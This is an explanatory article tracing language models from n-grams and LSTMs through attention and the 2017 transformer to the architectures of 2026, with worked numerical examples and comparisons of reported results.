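# The transformer, few-shot learning, and the attempt to explain what language models compute

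## Language models before 2017 and how they were studied

A language model is a computer program that computes a probability for every word that could come next in a text. Early language models were mostly parts of larger systems. For example, a translation program proposed several candidate sentences, and the language model helped to rank them. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models have used since. In 2020 OpenAI showed with GPT-3, a very large transformer, that one language model can carry out many tasks when its input includes a few examples of them. Its developers had not written a procedure for those tasks and could not say what procedure the network followed.

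Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a model does by studying the computations inside its network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it. It traces attempts to close this gap back to networks much older than the transformer. Most of the field's basic vocabulary also predates the transformer.

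### Predicting the next token

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, usually has tens of thousands of entries. Because it includes pieces of words, a vocabulary of this size can represent rare names and typing errors. Some older models used whole words instead, with a catch-all symbol for any word not in the vocabulary, and others used single characters.

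The simplest language models, called n-gram models, predict the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in a large body of text. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A model that counts three-word sequences uses only "city in", so it may well continue with "India". Counting longer sequences does not help much, because most long sentences have never occurred before, and Hanada puts the practical limit at four or five words.

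Neural networks do not need an exact match because they turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called its embedding. Training moves the embeddings of tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, so what the network learns about one token carries over to the others. Differences between embeddings can also have meaning. In one well-known method, the vector for "France" minus the vector for "Paris" plus the vector for "Rome" is close to the vector for "Italy".

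The vectors then pass through layers. A basic layer takes a vector x and computes

x′ = f(Wx + b)

where W is a table of numbers, b is another vector, and f is a simple function such as "replace every negative number with zero". Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single multiplication, and depth would add nothing. The numbers in W and b, together with the embeddings, are the network's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when people use the model. The numbers in x and x′ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. More training changes the parameters; a different input changes only the activations.

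The last layer produces one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Probabilities computed this way are always positive and sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

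Training needs a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the right token had a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the same as a blind choice among four equally likely tokens.

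A training program calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the next word at each point.

### Recurrent networks and their two difficulties

A layer of the kind above takes an input of fixed size, and sentences vary in length. The usual solution before 2017 was the recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, as its memory of everything so far:

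hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U eₜ + b)

Here eₜ is the embedding of the token at position t, and hₜ₋₁ is the state from the previous position. The same W, U and b apply at every position. The network uses hₜ to compute its scores for token t + 1.

The formula has two drawbacks. The first is that it limits speed, because the state at position 1,000 depends on the state at position 999, which depends on the one at 998. The computer therefore has to work through a text in order, however many processors it has. Vaswani and colleagues called this the fundamental constraint on recurrent models. Batching several texts together helps, but memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

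The other consequence is that distant words can affect each other only through the steps in between. If each step preserves nine tenths of an earlier word's influence, about half a per cent remains after fifty steps, whereas if each step multiplies the influence by 1.1, it grows more than a hundredfold. The corrections sent back through the network during training shrink or explode in the same way, so the network has trouble learning that a word near the start of a paragraph matters at the end. Hanada estimates that a simple recurrent network typically loses its memory within about ten steps.

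Long short-term memory, or LSTM, a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases the second problem. It adds a separate memory vector c with the update

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

in which ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, g holds candidate new content, and f and i are now "gates", vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and the previous state. Where f is close to 1 and i close to 0, an entry of the memory passes through unchanged. A well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps. It still has to take those steps one after another, and its memory has a fixed number of entries.

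### Translation and the first attention mechanism

The fixed-size memory was most limiting in machine translation. In the encoder-decoder design of 2014, one recurrent network, the encoder, read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector, which was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty. A second network, the decoder, generated the translation from that vector word by word.

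Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was the bottleneck, and they removed it. Their encoder kept one vector hⱼ for every source word. Before the decoder produced the i-th word of the translation, a small network compared the decoder's current state with each hⱼ and gave every source position a score eᵢⱼ. Softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted average:

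αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

They called this attention. Each output word gets its own mixture cᵢ of the source, so the model can use a distant source word as easily as a near one. The weights come from differentiable functions, so the scoring network trains together with the rest of the model, and nobody has to supply word-by-word alignments.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a plain encoder-decoder and a version with attention on the same English–French data, using the same procedure, and tested them on 3,003 sentences that were not in the training data. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. With training sentences of up to fifty words, the plain model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to thirty words scored 21.50, still higher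 than the plain model trained on the longer ones. The older phrase-based system Moses scored higher than all of these on the full test, at 33.30, largely because the neural models had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, an attention model trained for longer scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

The gains were clearest on long sentences. In one test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The model without attention translated this into the French for "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated it correctly.

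The weights could also be plotted to show which positions in the source sentence the network drew on for each word it produced. For "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then on "Economic", then on "European". Such a plot is an imperfect account of how the network translates, because the encoder was recurrent and had already mixed information from the surrounding words into each hⱼ. A large weight on a position is therefore not quite the same as a large weight on the word at that position.

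Attention spread to image captioning, speech recognition and summarisation within about two years, according to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (Soydaner, 2022). Nearly all of these systems added attention to a recurrent network. The transformer later used attention without recurrence.

### One model, one task

The translation experiment followed the normal pattern of the time. Researchers chose a task, trained a model for it, and scored the model on held-out data, which are examples of the task kept out of training. The separation matters because a network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples. When examples were scarce, engineers could start from a network that had already learned something related, replace its last layer, and continue training on the new task. This process, called fine-tuning, changes the network's parameters and usually produces another model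 for one task.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, pointed out that most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model with a crude rule can still have a good average score on held-out data. To distinguish the crude rule from the right one, they tested the agreement of English verbs with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to match "keys". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would predict "is". Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor.

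They took about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained small LSTMs on a tenth of them. An LSTM trained directly to predict whether the verb was singular or plural erred 0.83% of the time. This alone was weak evidence that it had learned grammar, because a version that saw only the nouns in each sentence erred just 4.2% of the time. The gap was much wider in sentences with four attractors between subject and verb, where the full network erred 17.6% of the time and the nouns-only version up to 84%.

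An LSTM trained as an ordinary language model did much worse. Linzen and colleagues checked whether it gave "are" a higher probability than "is", and found that it was wrong 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Making the model larger did not seem to solve the problem, since a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters, the state of the art at the time, still chose wrongly in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of grammar and that it needs more direct training.

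About sixteen months later, *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) overturned that conclusion. They trained LSTM language models with more careful tuning and ran them on the 2016 test sentences. Their model greatly outperformed the Google one and came close to the network trained directly on agreement, although it had at most 650 units per layer against Google's 8,192. They could not say which difference in training explained the improvement.

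They also made the test stricter. A network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, so they replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the models chose the right form in 92.1% of the original sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for native speakers. The models scored lower in English, at 81.0% and 74.1%, though that test used only 41 original sentences. Across 68 versions of the model in each language, those with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement. Training to predict the next word had apparently taught the models some grammar, and the failure of 2016 had more to do with the particular models than with the training objective.

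### Reading single neurons

Tests like these examine only a network's inputs and outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) looked inside. They trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time, on *War and Peace* and on Linux source code, then coloured each character of a passage according to the value of one memory cell, a single entry of the vector c. Most work of this kind relied on visual inspection, and some cells were easy to interpret. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed until the line break, in effect counting the line's length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training had never sent corrections back over more than 100 characters. Others tracked brackets, comments or the depth of indentation in code.

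The LSTM's predictions also suggested that it used long-range information. It beat a model that could see only the last 20 characters, and its advantage was large on closing brackets and line breaks, which depend on text further back. However, the evidence about individual cells shows only that their values correlate with properties of the text. Karpathy and colleagues did not alter the quotation cell to see whether the predicted quotation marks changed, and they selected the interpretable cells from a network in which many others had no obvious interpretation.

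Karpathy and colleagues also found a weakness in how the network used recent text. In "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", a network that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed on the second in nearly the same way, even though the name had just appeared. One known remedy was to keep training the model on the test text as it processed it, so that the first "Mary" changed the parameters before the second arrived. Karpathy and colleagues suggested another remedy, which was to let the model attend to its recent history.

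A larger network was not much better at using longer context. Going from about 50,000 parameters to 1.3 million removed some 44,000 errors, but 81% of those were local errors that a simple model based on counts of short character sequences could have fixed. The researchers took this as some evidence that progress might need new architectures and not just bigger models, which was a reasonable guess given the narrow range of sizes they tested.

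All of these researchers knew what they were looking for. A translation can be compared with a reference translation, agreement has a right answer, and a quotation mark is either open or closed. A model trained only on next-token prediction may also translate or do arithmetic when its input calls for it. There is no list of its tasks and no matching held-out set, and its parameters are the same whichever task it does. How does this change the work of testing such a model and of explaining it?

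## How a transformer turns text into a prediction

People can test a model using only its inputs and outputs, but to explain it they have to refer to its parts. A transformer is built from a few kinds of parts, repeated many times. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

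Vaswani and colleagues (2017) designed the original transformer for translation, with a six-block encoder for the source sentence and a six-block decoder for the translation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler design that became standard for language models, which keeps only the decoder and continues a single text. Suppose a decoder-only model with the dimensions of the 2017 base model receives the text "The keys to the cabinet". A good model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

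### Embeddings and positions

If each word is one token, the model looks up five embeddings of 512 numbers each. These vectors carry no information about word order. Unlike a recurrent network, which reads the words one after another, self-attention has no built-in way to track their order. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, a 2026 monograph, proves that self-attention is permutation equivariant, which means that shuffling the input vectors only shuffles the output vectors in the same way. Without added information about word order, "dog" would get the same output vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

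Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position in the text and i numbers the 256 pairs of entries, starting from 0. At position 3, the first pair is sin 3 and cos 3, or about 0.14 and −0.99. The pairs repeat at different rates, a little like the hands of a clock. The first repeats roughly every 6 positions and the last roughly every 60,000.

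Moving k positions along the text rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point, so one multiplication turns the code for any position into the code for the position k tokens later. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to help the model learn relative positions, such as "the previous token". They also tried learning a vector for each position, which scored almost the same (25.7 BLEU against 25.8). They kept the sines and cosines because these might work on texts longer than any in training.

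### One attention step by hand

An attention head computes three shorter vectors at each position, by multiplying the current vector x by three tables of parameters:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

The names query, key and value come from database lookup. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more the value at that key's position contributes to the output.

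In Bahdanau's translation model, a small network computed the scores, and the decoder read from a different text, the source sentence. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. The score is a dot product, for which the head multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into tables Q, K and V gives the whole computation in one line:

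Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in each key. Apart from the division by √d_k, this form of attention already existed. Vaswani and colleagues preferred it to Bahdanau's because computers have very fast routines for multiplying tables of numbers.

Take a head with d_k = 4 at the third position of a text. Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys at the three positions are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

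0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.76, 0.33)

Most of the output comes from the first position, with a little from the other two. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could in the same way carry information about the plural "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does this.

Without the division, the scores 4, 2 and 0 would give weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The difference is modest here but grows with d_k. If the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries also has variance 1, so the sum of d_k such products has variance d_k and standard deviation √d_k. The base model has d_k = 64, so raw scores would typically be around 8 in magnitude, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other.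 Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1 for any d_k.

Large scores mainly cause problems in training. When softmax gives a position a weight p, that weight changes with the position's score at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.22 for a weight of 0.67 but only 0.0001 for a weight of 0.9999, so training can barely correct a head that already gives one position nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was happening. Their suspicion fitted an earlier finding that unscaled dot products did worse than Bahdanau's kind of attention when the keys were large, but their own table of variants includes no model without the scaling.

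### Causal masking

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once. In the example, it has to predict "keys" at "The", "to" at "keys", and so on. If the position of "The" could read from the position of "keys", the model could copy the answer and would learn nothing useful for generating new text.

A causal mask prevents this. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no weight. If the query in the worked example had belonged to the second position, the mask would remove the third score. The remaining scores, 2 and 1, would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output would be (0.73, 0.27).

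The mask lets a model train on a passage of 1,000 tokens in parallel, making a prediction at every position in a single pass. Generation is still sequential, because the model needs each new token before it can predict the next one. A new token cannot change anything computed at earlier positions, so programs store the keys and values from those positions in a key-value cache and run the network only for the newest position.

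### Several heads

Softmax gives a head one set of weights per position, and the head returns one average. If a word needs information from its subject and also from the word just before it, a single average blurs the two. The transformer therefore runs several heads side by side, each with its own parameters:

headᵢ = Attention(QWᵢ^Q, KWᵢ^K, VWᵢ^V)

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head₁, …, head_h) W^O

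Here Q, K and V are the vectors that enter the layer, and each head's own tables W project them to a smaller size. The base model has eight heads, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. Concat joins the heads' outputs end to end into 512 numbers, and W^O mixes these into the vector that leaves the layer. Because each head is small, eight of them take about as much computation as one full-size head.

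Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the amount of computation constant. On their development set, which is data for comparing designs before the final test, one head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and thirty-two heads scored 25.4. Using smaller keys also lowered the score, to 25.1 with eight heads and a d_k of 16. They reported one score per design and no estimate of chance variation, so the difference between one head and eight is more convincing than differences of a few tenths.

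### The rest of the block and the output

The model adds the attention layer's output to the vector that went in, then adds the feed-forward layer's output to that sum. Engineers call each addition a residual connection, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information from the embedding can survive many blocks. The additions also give the corrections sent back during training a short route to the early blocks.

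Repeated addition can make the numbers grow, so the model also normalises them. Layer normalisation takes a vector z and computes

LayerNorm(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and γ and β are learned. Ignoring γ and β, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The 2017 model normalised after each addition, computing LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where Sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward layer.

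The feed-forward layer applies the same function at every position and moves nothing between positions:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the base model, W₁ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ shrinks the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers is the activation of one neuron. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, −1), no bias and output weights (0, 3) has an activation of 1 for the input (2, 1), so it adds (0, 3) to the output. For the input (1, 2), the weighted sum is −1, which becomes zero, so the neuron adds nothing. Ferrando and colleagues describe the layer as a kind of memory in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights hold what to add when that pattern is present.

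A feed-forward layer has more parameters than a self-attention layer. In the base model, the two tables of a feed-forward layer hold about 2.1 million numbers, while the four tables of a self-attention layer hold about 1.05 million.

After the last block, the model takes the vector at the position of "cabinet" and multiplies it by one more table, the unembedding matrix, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the 2017 model, the embedding and unembedding tables used the same numbers. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, the shared table had about 19 million entries, more than a quarter of the base model's 65 million parameters.

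### What attention pays for its short paths

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the alternatives on three measures. The table below shows how each measure grows, leaving out constant factors, where n is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries in each vector. A convolutional layer combines each position with its neighbours in a small window, k tokens wide.

| Layer type | Operations per layer | Steps that must follow one another | Longest path between two positions |
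|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | 1 | log_k(n) |
| Self-attention within a neighbourhood of r tokens | r · n · d | 1 | n/r |

The last two columns correspond to the two difficulties of recurrent networks. A self-attention layer can process all positions at the same time, and it carries information from the first token to the thousandth in one step. Convolutional layers can also process positions in parallel, but a model needs several of them to connect distant words. The logarithm in the table is for convolutions whose windows have gaps that widen from layer to layer. With ordinary windows, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to n/k.

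The first column shows a drawback of attention. Every position compares its query with the key of every other position, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, n² · d is about 1.3 million and n · d² about 13 million, so attention needs about a tenth of the computation. At 5,000 tokens, it needs about ten times as much as the alternative. In 2017 most translation systems worked on single sentences, so the quadratic term hardly mattered.

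The comparison slightly understates the computation attention needs, because n² · d covers only the comparing and averaging. Computing the queries, keys and values takes another n · d² operations, as does the feed-forward layer. For short texts, a transformer block therefore needs about as much computation as a recurrent layer or more. Its advantage is that a graphics processor can do the work in parallel.

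### The translation experiments of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The full encoder-decoder used attention in three places. The encoder's self-attention had no mask, because the whole source sentence is available from the start. The decoder had masked self-attention, followed by a layer that took its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. This layer served the same purpose as Bahdanau's attention.

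The base model trained for 100,000 steps in 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. A larger version called "big", with vectors of 1,024 entries, sixteen heads and 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps in three and a half days on the same machine. The table compares both with the strongest earlier systems. GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S was a convolutional one. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

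| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training operations, German | Training operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
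| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is more impressive than the French one. The base model scored higher than every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the lowest amount of training computation known for a competitor. The big model scored another point higher, but training it took as much computation as GNMT and more than the other single models. On French, the base model scored lower than every earlier system in the table, and only the big model did better. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and the results table but 41.0 in the text. Either figure is the best for a single model, but only 41.8 is higher than the best ensemble's score.

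Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training computation in the last two columns by multiplying training time by the number of processors and a guess at each processor's sustained speed, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The results show that a translation model can do without recurrence and train quickly, but they also leave open how much of the gain came from replacing recurrence with attention. Bahdanau and colleagues had trained models with and without attention using the same procedure, whereas the transformer was compared with published systems that had their own training methods. The transformer's training was carefully tuned. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rose for the first 4,000 steps and then fell. Training also used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network does not rely too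 much on any of them. Without dropout, the base model's score on the development set fell from 25.8 to 24.6, a bigger drop than from using a single attention head.

To see whether the design worked outside translation, Vaswani and colleagues also trained a four-block transformer on constituency parsing, which means dividing a sentence into nested phrases. Standard recurrent encoder-decoders had done poorly on this task with little training data. Trained on only about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the transformer scored 91.3 on F1, which combines the share of correct phrases a parser finds with the share of its phrases that are correct. The best comparable parser scored 91.7. With about 17 million additional sentences labelled by earlier parsers, the transformer reached 92.7. A model trained on several tasks at once had scored 93.0, and the Recurrent Neural Network Grammar,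 which was designed for sentence structure, had scored 93.3. The transformer's results were strong for a design with almost no tuning for grammar, but the model performed only one task and was trained from scratch on parsing data.

### What has changed since 2017

Later models are much larger, but most of the 2017 design has survived. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds the models of 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2 from 2019. *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a 2026 survey of systems built around language models, still calls the transformer the dominant backbone. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), developers describe their fully open model from September 2026, which shows how the individual parts have changed.

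| | Transformer, base (2017) | ZGCM-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million | 7.39 billion |
| Blocks | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 32 decoder |
| Entries in the running vector | 512 | 4,096 |
| Entries inside the feed-forward layer | 2,048 | 11,008 |
| Heads | 8 | 32 for queries, 8 for keys and values |
| Entries per head | 64 | 128 |
| Position information | added to the embeddings | rotation of about a third of each query and key |
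| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward function | max(0, ·) | SwiGLU |

Dropping the encoder made the model simpler. For a task such as translation, a decoder-only model processes a single text, with the source sentence first and the translation after it, and applies the same masked self-attention to both parts.

Modern models have moved the normalisation step. They compute x + Sublayer(Norm(x)), which normalises only the copy of the vector that enters each sublayer and leaves the running vector as a plain sum. Many use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry without first subtracting the mean. Some, including ZGCM-1, also normalise the queries and keys before comparing them, which limits the size of the scores more directly than dividing by √d_k does.

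Most current models no longer add position vectors to the embeddings. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the score between a query at m and a key at n is

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

The positions appear on the right-hand side only as the difference n − m, so the formula now includes the relative distance that Vaswani and colleagues hoped the model would learn to extract. Recent designs often rotate only some of the entries, so that the rest of the score depends on content alone. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, an October 2026 paper, Google's open model Gemma 4 uses only the fastest quarter of the possible rotation speeds in some layers. The paper's own models have a similar design, which let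 the researchers extend them to longer texts without special adjustments.

The feed-forward layer has gained a gate, somewhat like those in an LSTM. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the now common SwiGLU form:

MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

SiLU is a smooth variant of "replace negative numbers with zero". The layer computes two expanded vectors and multiplies them entry by entry, so one controls how much of the other gets through. This takes three tables of parameters instead of two, so developers often make the middle of the layer narrower. In ZGCM-1 the middle is about 2.7 times as wide as the running vector, compared with 4 times in 2017, which keeps the number of parameters almost the same for a running vector of a given width.

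### Larger models and longer texts

Other changes reduce computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small scoring function, the router, picks a few of them for each token. The idea is older than the transformer, and one of the earlier translation systems in the 2017 comparison used it. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version of Gemma 4 that picks 8 of 128 experts for each token and adds one that every token uses. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion of them for any one token. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 82.6, against 85.2 for a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters that uses its full feed-forward layers for every token. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce storage, because the computer still has to hold all the experts.

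The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, which has become a problem with long texts. For a text of a million tokens, each head in each full attention layer makes about half a trillion comparisons, even with the causal mask. The key-value cache also grows with every token. If all 32 blocks of ZGCM-1 kept keys and values for the whole text, and each of its 32 query heads had its own, the cache would hold about 262,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number and the model's maximum length of 256,000 tokens, that is well over 100 gigabytes. ZGCM-1 uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share one set of keys and values, and this makes the cache four times smaller. It also alternates full attention with sliding-window layers, in which a position can read only from recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had proposed limiting attention to a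 neighbourhood as future work.

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Suppose a head skipped the softmax and used the raw dot products as weights. Its output at position t would be the sum of (qₜ · kⱼ)vⱼ over all positions j up to t. The head can then combine the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ,  outputₜ = qₜSₜ

With 128 entries in each key and value, the table S has 16,384 entries, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. But the model updates S token by token, and as with the hidden state of a recurrent network, once a token has been added, the head can no longer look it up separately. Practical versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, have better rules for keeping and overwriting what is in S, but S is still a summary of the earlier tokens.

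*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared models of similar size under controlled conditions, and none was best overall. Gated DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size state, did better than a rotary transformer on a task that tests how broadly a model can reason. Mamba2, which also has a fixed-size state, did best on tasks that test knowledge. The rotary transformer was best at reasoning in many successive steps and at handling nested structure.

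Many developers now mix the two. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 publicly documented releases by their attention design. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from the first nine months of 2026. These figures are better evidence of a trend than of market share, because the researchers, who work at Alibaba, chose the releases. Their "hybrid" category also includes models that only alternate full attention with sliding windows.

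Tan and colleagues also looked at eleven of the highest-scoring models with public weights in September 2026. Five of them have layers with a fixed-size state. One is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them per token, and has three such layers for every layer of ordinary attention. All eleven still have some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. Nobody seems to have built a leading open model without this ability yet, although a leaderboard cannot show whether attention is the reason these models score well. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has changed direction twice. It started with a linear hybrid, went back to full attention, and then moved to a design in which most layers read only selected parts of the text.

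### What developers disclose

Such comparisons are possible because many developers publish their models' weights and configuration files. In *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka describes his online collection of architecture diagrams, which covers 93 models and lists details such as the number of layers and the type of attention.

Developers of many leading closed models disclose far less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer that accepts up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, but does not give the number of parameters, layers or experts, or the type of attention. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers the architecture of a model from August 2026 only by referring readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Outside researchers can test such a model through its inputs and outputs,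 but without the weights they cannot trace each step the model takes in processing a sentence.

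## Why transformers could be made larger, and how loss falls as they grow

The transformer's design doesn't fix its size, so developers made it larger by widening the running vector and stacking more blocks. The largest language models that use all their parameters for every token grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020.

Models of this size take so much computation that developers have to spread the work over many processors, which is much easier without recurrence. GPT-3 trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. A recurrent network would need at least 2,048 successive steps to process one passage, while GPT-3 processes all the positions together and runs only its 96 blocks in order, however long the passage is. It processed about 3.2 million tokens, or some 1,560 passages, for each adjustment of its parameters.

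### From translation to general pretraining

Translation needs pairs of matching sentences, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GPT, a decoder with 12 blocks and a running vector of 768 numbers. In the first stage, now known as pretraining, the researchers used ordinary text, training the model to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Then they added one output layer and fine-tuned the model on labelled examples, separately for each task. When a task involved two sentences, they joined the sentences with a marker in between, so the rest of the network could stay as it was.

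GPT improved on the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. Radford and colleagues also tested how much the architecture and pretraining each contributed. The full model averaged 74.7 over eight tests. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average to 69.1, and removing pretraining lowered it to 59.9. Pretraining therefore seems to have contributed more than the architecture. The LSTM had only one layer, which makes it a weak baseline for a 12-block transformer.

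They also tried the model on some tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Results on tests like this improved steadily during pretraining.

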